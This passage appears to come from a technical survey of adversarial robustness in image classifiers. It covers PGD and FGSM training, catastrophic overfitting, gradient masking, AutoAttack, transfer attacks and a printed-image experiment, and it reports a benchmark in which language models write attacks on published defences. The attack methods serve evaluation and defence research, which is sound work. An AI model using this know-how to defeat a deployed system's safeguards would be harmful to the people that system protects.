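| PGD as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
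| PGD images from a copy | 96.0% | 64.2% |

The strongest PGD attack used 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. No other attack in the table did better, although the networks had trained only against a shorter version of the PGD attack.

The MNIST network is robust partly because it thresholds pixels, which works well on handwritten digits. When Mądry and colleagues inspected its first layer, they found that it used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer did little more than compare each pixel with a threshold. An attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise a blank pixel to 0.3 and lower an inked one to 0.7, so a threshold between those values restores the original digit. Pixel values in photographs have no such gap, which probably explains much of the difference between 89.3% and 45.8%. But when the researchers built such features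 into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD still fooled the networks on every test image.

PGD training also needs larger networks. A robust classifier must correctly classify the whole box of permitted changes around each training image, which may require a more complicated boundary than classifying the images alone. The smallest MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

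The main drawback is that a k-step attack adds k gradient computations to every weight update, so seven-step training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

### One-step training with a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to one-step training but started each attack from a random point within the budget, then took one signed step and clipped the result. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255 against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

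| Start of the training attack | Step | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD, for comparison | 2/255 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

One-step training with a step of 10/255 came within five percentage points of seven-step training and took 12 minutes instead of 69. One-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, while PGD took 17 with the same training schedule. Mądry and colleagues' original code took 83 hours on the same hardware, so most of the speed-up over that code came from a different network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs fewer passes over the data.

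A network trained against a weak attack may only appear robust. Wong and colleagues checked this on small MNIST networks, for which an exact method can determine whether any adversarial example exists. With a budget of 0.1, they proved that for 96.8% of the test images, no permitted change could fool the network trained with the one-step attack, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained network. The robustness was therefore real for these networks, but the exact method was too slow to check a budget of 0.3 or larger networks.

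### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. During one-step training, the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to almost zero, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on the training images and badly on new ones, but here PGD fools the network even on the training images, because the network has overfitted to FGSM.

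Wong and colleagues suggested that the training images were too uniform. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by exactly ε, so the network is never trained on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), using a modified form of ten-step PGD training. The modified form reached a robust accuracy of 50.64% and the standard form 50.48%, and they concluded that variety is not crucial.

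Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter, and so makes the linear approximation more accurate. If the direction of the step does not depend on the starting point, the root mean square change per pixel value is 0.82ε for a step of ε and 0.89ε for a step of 1.25ε. A step of 2ε always ends at the edge of the budget, so the change is exactly ε, as in plain FGSM. This matches Wong and colleagues' results, in which training collapsed with a step of 2ε but not with the two smaller steps. It also implies that a random start stops helping when the budget is large enough, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed.

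A random start also fails when training runs longer. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), it delayed the collapse from the 20th pass over the data to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the success of short runs to the network's ability to recover from collapse. Its experiments used plain FGSM without a random start, but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever training collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust.

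The 2026 paper *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. According to this account, the network learns to respond to the perturbation instead of the photograph, much as in label leaking.

### The collapse, batch by batch

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two of these recordings, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0. The training attack no longer produced harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on clean images.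 Accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, so it did not reveal the collapse either.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged network stayed robust throughout the collapse. Along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy. Training follows the slope of the loss, so almost nothing pushes the collapsed weights back toward the average.

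This suggests resetting the weights to their average when accuracy under PGD drops. Pan checks a small validation set after every pass over the data and resets when accuracy falls more than eight percentage points below its best. In one run, this threshold led to a final robust accuracy of 50.61%. A ten-point threshold triggered the reset one pass later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the final robust accuracy was 7.94%.

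The remedy doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too. Pan therefore combines it with penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. With the penalties alone, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. When resets were added, none of four did, but Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

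### Other remedies and their cost

*SORA* (2026) groups earlier remedies by strategy, such as adding noise or adapting the step size. N-FGSM adds more noise before the step and leaves out the clipping. FGSM-PGI, by Jia and colleagues, starts each attack from a perturbation saved earlier in training. GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises the network when its input gradient changes direction between the clean image and a random point nearby, which keeps the loss closer to linear. NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images across a whole batch.

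The table gives accuracies under AutoAttack from Pan's comparison, all with a budget of 8/255. For every method, the training program kept the weights with the best validation accuracy against PGD, so runs that later collapsed do not score zero.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% |
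| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% |
| Pan's penalties and resets | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |

Several one-step methods beat plain PGD training, but the best of them only match PGD training with averaged weights, which does about six percentage points better than plain PGD training on CIFAR-10. Pan's method takes about half as long as PGD training. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, Pan's method never reset the weights, so its lead there comes from the penalties. NuAT shows that a remedy tuned on one dataset can fail on another.

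Some remedies cancel the time savings of one-step training. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports that GradAlign took 3.02 hours to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.34 hours for ten-step PGD training and 0.89 hours for FGSM-PGI.

You and Lee changed the loss instead of the attack. The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the logits with limited curvature, so if z and z′ are the logits for the clean and attacked image,

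J(z′) ≤ J(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇J(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖₂²

They train the network to minimise the right-hand side, which rewards correct answers on clean images and small changes in the logits. Training this way raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM and from 48.33% to 49.91% for PGD training, but lowered it from 43.34% to 38.48% for FGSM from a random start. You and Lee suggest that in the last case the new loss smooths the network around poorly chosen perturbations.

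### Present records and the cost in clean accuracy

In Bunzel's comparison from July 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. It is a very large network, a WideResNet-94-16, and uses MeanSparse, a method for making a network's internal features sparser after training. MeanSparse also ranks first on the other three benchmarks that Bunzel covers. These figures come from RobustBench, whose newest models date from 2024.

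Smaller networks remain far behind the record. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, report a robust accuracy of 51.65% and a clean accuracy of 82.76% for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best balance among the twelve methods they compare on that network. This robust accuracy is nearly 24 percentage points below the record, which fits the earlier evidence that robustness needs capacity, though the training methods also differ.

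Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. The table shows the most robust model on each benchmark and how far its clean accuracy falls below that of the best undefended model. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy among all defended models that Bunzel matched to an undefended model with the same architecture.

| Benchmark | Clean | Robust | Below best undefended model | Average loss, same architecture |
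|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 21.0 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 12.2 points | 8.5 points |

On CIFAR-10, the robust model's accuracy on clean images is 5.9 percentage points lower than that of the best undefended model, so it makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes. This gap also reflects differences in architecture. The last column avoids this problem, but its CIFAR-100 figure is based on only ten models.

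Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on clean images; in 2014 it lowered the clean error on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that it acts as a regulariser, which helps a network that overfits a small dataset but hurts one that already underfits its training images. Other researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to the complicated decision boundary that a robust classifier needs.

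Wang and colleagues tested how much the images closest to that boundary contribute. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and selected the correctly classified images that an attack could flip with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on these images barely changed the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved its clean accuracy. Weakening it on the remaining images made the network much less robust. Part of the lost accuracy therefore seems avoidable. Compared with PGD training, their full method, which also adds a consistency penalty, raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%, so it recovered only a small part of the loss.

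## When the attack fails and the model only looks robust

Robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. PGD exposes weaknesses that FGSM misses, but it can still fail on a vulnerable model if the gradients are useless, the steps are too short or the loss is unsuitable. Each cause has symptoms a tester can look for.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer lead an attacker to adversarial examples, although such examples still exist. Suppose that a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classification. The loss then changes only in jumps, and the input gradient is zero between them. Its sign is also zero, so FGSM returns the original image. But the rounding does not stop an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. If pixel values are spread evenly, the attacker can push nearly two thirds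 of them across a jump. Each of these values then changes by 0.1 after rounding, about three times the attacker's budget.

An attacker can get past this defence by applying the rounding when computing the loss and ignoring it when computing the gradient. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced this technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), where they re-examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Of the seven that relied on masked gradients, they broke six completely and one partly. Later papers differ on how many defences were broken. Talluri's *Auto-ART* (2026) gives seven, while *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, gives eight.

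Masking can also arise by accident. In 2017, Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that training against a one-step attack can make the loss curve sharply around each image, so that the gradient at the image itself points in a poor direction. A short distance away, the gradient is more useful. They therefore spent part of the budget, α, on a random step before computing the gradient:

x′ = x + α · sign(r), where r is random noise

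x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x′, y))

Like FGSM, this attack uses only one gradient and stays within the same perturbation budget. If it fools the model far more often than FGSM does, the gradient at the clean image was probably misleading. A modest improvement is weaker evidence, because a random start also helped against the normally trained networks that Mądry and colleagues tested.

The attack is also at fault if white-box attackers do worse than attackers who see only the model's outputs, because white-box attackers have more information. The same is true if accuracy stays above the level of guessing once the budget reaches half the pixel range, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

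Decision trees show the first symptom clearly because they divide the possible inputs into boxes and give every input in a box the same score, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the scores of many trees, on a task of detecting fraudulent web addresses. They averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, measured in standard deviations of each input feature. An attack that estimates the gradient from small trial changes left this average at 98.0%, compared with a clean accuracy of 98.1%, and allowing it more trial changes did not help. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, lowered the average to 36.2%.

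Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, found a similar pattern in neural networks. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network guesses a class, sometimes at random, and training makes correct guesses more likely. The table compares two small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
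|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| Auto-PGD | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD images from an ordinarily trained network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The advantage of 51 percentage points under PGD almost disappears under every other attack. The PGD test used an ℓ2 budget of 7.0, fourteen times the usual one, so the table can be used to compare the two networks but not the attacks. The gradients at successive PGD steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the ordinary network and about −0.2 in the other, so each step in the second network partly undid the one before.

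Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more durable gain. Accuracy under Square Attack rose from 19.6% with adversarial training alone to 32.4% with both, and masked gradients cannot explain this because Square Attack doesn't use gradients. But Zou and colleagues trained the reinforcement-learning networks for 2,000 passes over the data and the others for 100, so the longer training may account for part of the gain.

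Adversarially trained networks can also have masked gradients. Talluri describes work on TRADES, a common form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. In that work, some combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight led to masked gradients.

### Steps that are too short

Rajhans and Khawarev had earlier found that PGD was weaker than FGSM against a small neural network that detects attacks in network traffic. To find out why, they ran ten-step PGD at each of five step sizes, again averaging accuracy over budgets up to 0.30.

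| Attack | Distance that ten steps can cover | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 71.3% |
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6% |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1% |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4% |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50 | 67.9% |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00 | 67.4% |

PGD overtakes FGSM only when its ten steps can cover the largest budget, 0.30. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, so PGD leaves two thirds of that budget unused, while FGSM always uses all of it. Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently because they mistakenly say the ten steps add up to 0.30. They also attribute PGD's weaker results at small budgets to clipping, which they say keeps it from reaching the edge of the budget, but clipping leaves a value at the edge.

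They also regard the problem as specific to data scaled in this way, but the arithmetic is the same for images. A tester can check for the problem by multiplying the step size by the number of steps and comparing the result with the budget. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend a step equal to the budget divided by the number of steps, which is only just large enough to reach the edge.

### Losses that mislead the attack

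Even with sound gradients and long enough steps, PGD can fail because it maximises the cross-entropy loss. Written in terms of the logits z and probabilities p, the gradient of this loss is

∇ₓJ = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ

If the model gives the right answer a probability p_y close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, so both terms almost vanish. A small gradient doesn't weaken a signed attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. The attack starts to fail when the numbers become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

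A model can reach this point without becoming more robust. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 67%. Multiplying them by 1,000 doesn't change which class the model predicts, but the probabilities of the other classes fall below e⁻⁹⁹⁹, which a computer stores as zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found almost this situation in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly every entry of its input gradient was exactly zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much more effective.

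Cross-entropy also rewards the wrong thing. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that the change with the highest loss may leave the label correct while a change with a lower loss flips it. Suppose that a model with ten classes could give either of these outputs within the budget:

- 11% for the true class, 9% for one other class and 10% for each of the rest. The answer is right and the loss is 2.21.
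- 49% for the true class and 51% for one other class. The answer is wrong and the loss is 0.71.

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example, because a correctly classified input can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. With ten classes, the answer must be right if the loss is below ln 2 (0.69) and wrong if it is above ln 10 (2.30). Above ln 10, the true class has a probability below 10%, so another class must have a higher one. Between these limits, the answer can be right or wrong. The limits coincide with two classes, so the problem disappears, but the upper limit rises to 6.9 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

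Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), maximises the margin z_j − z_y by which a wrong class j beats the true class y. It runs once for each wrong class and keeps the image with the largest margin. A positive margin means the model misclassifies the image. If even the largest possible margin is not positive, no adversarial example exists within the budget. But this guarantee requires finding the true maximum, which gradient steps may miss. BETA also needs nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and would need 999 on ImageNet.

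### AutoAttack

Testers often choose a poor step size or loss without noticing, or tune an attack less carefully than their own defence. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every model, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the four use Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. The first step has size 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted range. Each later update combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous movement. In a run of 100 steps, the attack reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size in either of two cases:

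- fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last review raised the loss;
- the last review left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving its step size, the attack returns to the best image so far. It therefore searches widely at first and then more closely around the most promising point. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few steps, so running the attack for longer adds little.

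One version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator compares the true class with its strongest rival, so the loss is positive only if the model is wrong. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, it is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally and leaves the result at −0.5, so a model cannot hide its gradients by scaling up its logits. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which replaces the strongest rival with a chosen class t:

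−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

It runs this variant against the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image.

Croce and Hein also compared the effects of the step rule and the loss, using untargeted attacks on 43 defended models. The table gives the models' average accuracy under each combination. The fixed-step attack is the version of PGD that most often did best out of six.

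| Loss | PGD with a fixed step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowers accuracy by four to five percentage points, while the automatic step lowers it by one or two. The margin and DLR losses give similar results on average, but on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than five points better.

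The other two attacks in the set, FAB and Square Attack, look for adversarial examples that Auto-PGD misses. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label. It approximates the boundary between the true class and a target class with a flat surface and moves towards it, using gradients of the logits instead of gradients of a loss. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it brings the model closer to an error. It uses up to 5,000 trials per image.

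Croce and Hein tested over 50 published models from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one of the 49 models without random components, and for that one it came within 0.03 percentage points. The difference was more than ten points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table shows five CIFAR-10 models, published by Mądry, Atzmon, Chan, Xiao, Pang and their colleagues, with perturbation budgets of about 8/255.

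| Model | Clean | Reported robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
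| Pang | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

The three gradient attacks agree closely on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which lost only three points. On each of the other four models, at least one of the attacks fails badly. The cross-entropy attack leaves Pang and colleagues' model with 89.48% accuracy, although the model has no robustness. FAB doesn't fool Xiao and colleagues' model on a single image, but Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduces its accuracy to 20.44%. Gradient masking is often the reason a gradient-free attack succeeds where gradient attacks struggle. The DLR attack was the most dependable of the four, never doing more than 12 points worse than the best single attack on the same model.

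Attacks on defences with random components need a further adjustment, because the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at the same image before every step. In all nine tests of randomised defences, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported, by more than ten percentage points in seven of them. In one test it was 9.9%, compared with the reported 47.6%.

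BETA is simpler than AutoAttack and nearly as strong. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models of the time, accuracy after 30 steps of BETA was only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than after 100 steps of AutoAttack. But 30 steps of targeted Auto-PGD matched or slightly outperformed BETA on all nine. Attacking each likely wrong class separately therefore seems to matter more than which of the two attacks' losses is used.

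Robey and colleagues also used BETA for adversarial training. With PGD training, a network's robustness on new images often peaks and then declines, a problem called robust overfitting. The accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 against a ten-step PGD attack fell from 46.7% at its best to 39.9% at the end of training. With BETA training, it fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. BETA's advantage at the end of training was smaller against Auto-PGD, with 44.1% accuracy compared with 42.6% for PGD training.

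### Attacks designed for one defence

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its settings are the same for every model, so it cannot exploit a weakness specific to one model. Talluri cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. That attack addresses a problem with losses that are a difference of two terms, such as the margin. The gradient of one term can be much larger than the other's and push the attack in a poor direction.

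*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) automates part of the adaptation. The method builds on an attack that chooses a random weight for each logit, moves the image to change the weighted sum of the logits, and starts PGD from there. On 11 defended models, the successful weights were biased differently for each model. For some models, the successful starting points even raised the score of the true class. Liu and colleagues suggest that this results from gradient masking.

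Their attack learns this bias from a first run and uses it to choose later starting points. It also stops attacking the images that seem hardest and spends the saved steps on the others. On nearly 50 models, it used about a tenth as many steps as existing methods and found lower robust accuracies.

A fully adaptive attack requires someone to study the defence and work out how to defeat it. For example, if a defence uses a second network to detect and reject adversarial images, the attacker has to fool both networks at once. An attack on the classifier alone would produce images that the detector rejects, and the defence would look effective.

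Diffusion-based purification adds noise to an image and uses an image-generating model to remove it, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. According to Talluri, earlier tests of this defence used inaccurate gradients and sampled its randomness too few times. When both problems were corrected, the apparent robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote over several purified copies. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty published defences that later research showed to be ineffective, including thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020.

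### Looking at the path of an attack

A tester might hope to recognise a robust model by how the attack progresses. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD on three small networks, each with two convolutional layers. The networks classified small grey pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. One was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially with different budgets.

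| Training | Clean | PGD, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule tracked the attack on each network using 3,000 images that the network classified correctly. The loss rose similarly for the two adversarially trained networks, ending at averages of 0.39 and 0.44. Durgule concludes that one cannot tell from loss curves how robust a network is, because the two networks' accuracies differ by 60 percentage points at a budget of 0.2. However, the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only two points, so one would expect similar curves.

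Successive gradients agreed less in the more robust network, the opposite of what one might expect. At the first step, their average cosine similarity was 0.20, compared with 0.76 in the network trained with the smaller budget. Zou and colleagues found low agreement in a network that only looked robust, so low agreement does not distinguish real robustness from masking. Durgule tested the networks only with PGD, so masking could also account for part of the more robust network's lead.

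The number of steps before the label flips best distinguished the networks. The ordinary network usually failed at the first step, the next one failed at widely varying steps, and the most robust one often survived all twenty. But counting the images that survive every step amounts to measuring robust accuracy, so this measure is closely tied to the result it is supposed to explain. The study also covers only one simple dataset and one network design.

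### Testing defences with language models

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so they are an obvious candidate for automation. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), presents a benchmark that measures whether language models can write them. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. A model succeeds if its attack, within the standard budgets, reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy. The table combines results from March 2025 with those in the paper's conference version.

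| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of models | 87% | 37% |

Success on the exercises is a poor guide to success on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Opus 4 on the exercises but broke less than half as many published defences. Much of the difficulty was in getting the code to run and obtaining gradients from it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published defences running in a suitable form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. In the March tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

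A success on the benchmark does not settle whether the original defence works, because some of the implementations are simplified or may have poor settings. The conference results date from July 2025 and probably understate what current language models can do, because the models have become much better at programming since then.

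## Fooling models the attacker cannot see inside

Most of the attacks described so far need the target model's weights. An attacker without them has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model. Whether it also fools the target depends on how similar the two models are and how closely the attack has fitted the perturbation to the surrogate.

### Counting transfers

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. For each pair of networks, they attacked 1,000 images on the surrogate and kept those that it classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. The transfer rate is the share of these that the target also got wrong. This models an attacker who tries every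 image on the surrogate and sends only the successful ones to the target. They also counted the target's errors on all 1,000 altered images, as if the attacker had sent them all.

The table gives their results for one copy of Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Surrogate's error rate | Transfer rate to second Inception v3 | Transfer rate to Inception v4 | Second Inception v3's error rate on all images |
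|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| BIM | 78% | 46% | 33% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 100% | 13% | 9% | 32% |

Attacks that worked better on the surrogate transferred worse. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step methods were the best choice for an attacker without access to the target. The last column weakens that conclusion, because FGSM's lead over BIM almost disappears when all images are counted, not only those that fooled the surrogate. BIM fools the surrogate more often, so it causes about as many errors on the second network even though a smaller share of its successes transfer. FGSM may also succeed mainly on images that are easy to misclassify, which would raise its transfer rate. FGSM does keep a clear lead on a stricter test. It pushed the correct label out of the second network's top five predictions for 28% of all images, compared with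 17% for BIM.

The perturbation budget matters more for transfer than for a white-box attack. When Kurakin and colleagues raised it from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of images that fooled the surrogate rose by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%. Many transfer studies still use 16/255, four times the budget usually used to test defences on ImageNet.

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that multi-step attacks overfit to the surrogate's weights, but did not test this. Dong, Liao and colleagues developed the idea in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). Two networks learn similar decision boundaries around an image, but each also misclassifies small regions that the other does not. An attack that follows one network's loss step by step can end up in such a region. In their tests, BIM's success against three other networks gradually fell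 as the number of steps rose from one to ten.

FGSM may also have transferred better because its perturbations were longer, and length may help transfer whatever the direction. The version of BIM in the comparison used steps of ε/T, which bring a pixel value to the limit only if its gradient never changes sign.

### Through a printer and a camera

A camera also comes between the attacker's computation and the model's input. In the printing experiment from *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed for exact pixel values survive the process:

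1. They printed clean and altered images in pairs, several to a sheet, on an office printer at 600 dots per inch. Each sheet had a QR code in every corner.
2. They photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone in ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page but not controlling the angle, distance or lighting.
3. A program located the QR codes, corrected the perspective and cut out each picture at its original size. It discarded a photograph if it could not find all four codes, which typically cost 3–6% of the images.
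4. Inception v3 classified the cut-out pictures.

The attack did not account for the camera, so an attacker who accounts for it could do at least as well.

Accuracy alone does not show how many adversarial images the camera repaired, so they defined a destruction rate. Let C be 1 if the model classifies an image correctly and 0 if not, let xₖ and x′ₖ be the clean and altered versions of image k, and let T be the transformation, here printing and photographing:

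d = Σₖ C(xₖ)(1 − C(x′ₖ))C(T(x′ₖ)) / Σₖ C(xₖ)(1 − C(x′ₖ))

The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly after the transformation. If 50 digital images fool the model and it correctly classifies photographs of 10 of them, the destruction rate is 20%.

The researchers ran each test on 102 randomly chosen images, and again on 102 images selected to favour the attacker. For each selected image, the model classified the clean version correctly with at least 80% confidence, but its top five predictions for the altered version did not include the correct label.

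| Attack | Random images, 4/255 | Random images, 16/255 | Selected images, 4/255 | Selected images, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 46.7% | 12.5% | 32.4% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 52.4% | 40.4% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 90.3% | 72.2% | 91.9% | 87.5% |

FGSM's images survived best in every column. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the finer changes that repeated attacks make, and the results for the selected images support this explanation. Choosing the most successful attacks helped FGSM but hurt both repeated methods, probably because those methods reach high confidence through many small changes that only work together.

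Only successful attacks count, so the samples were small, with each rate for random images based on roughly 35 to 80 pictures. The measure also does not account for errors that the camera causes by itself. In the FGSM test with selected images at 16/255, the model misclassified 18% of the photographs of clean pictures.

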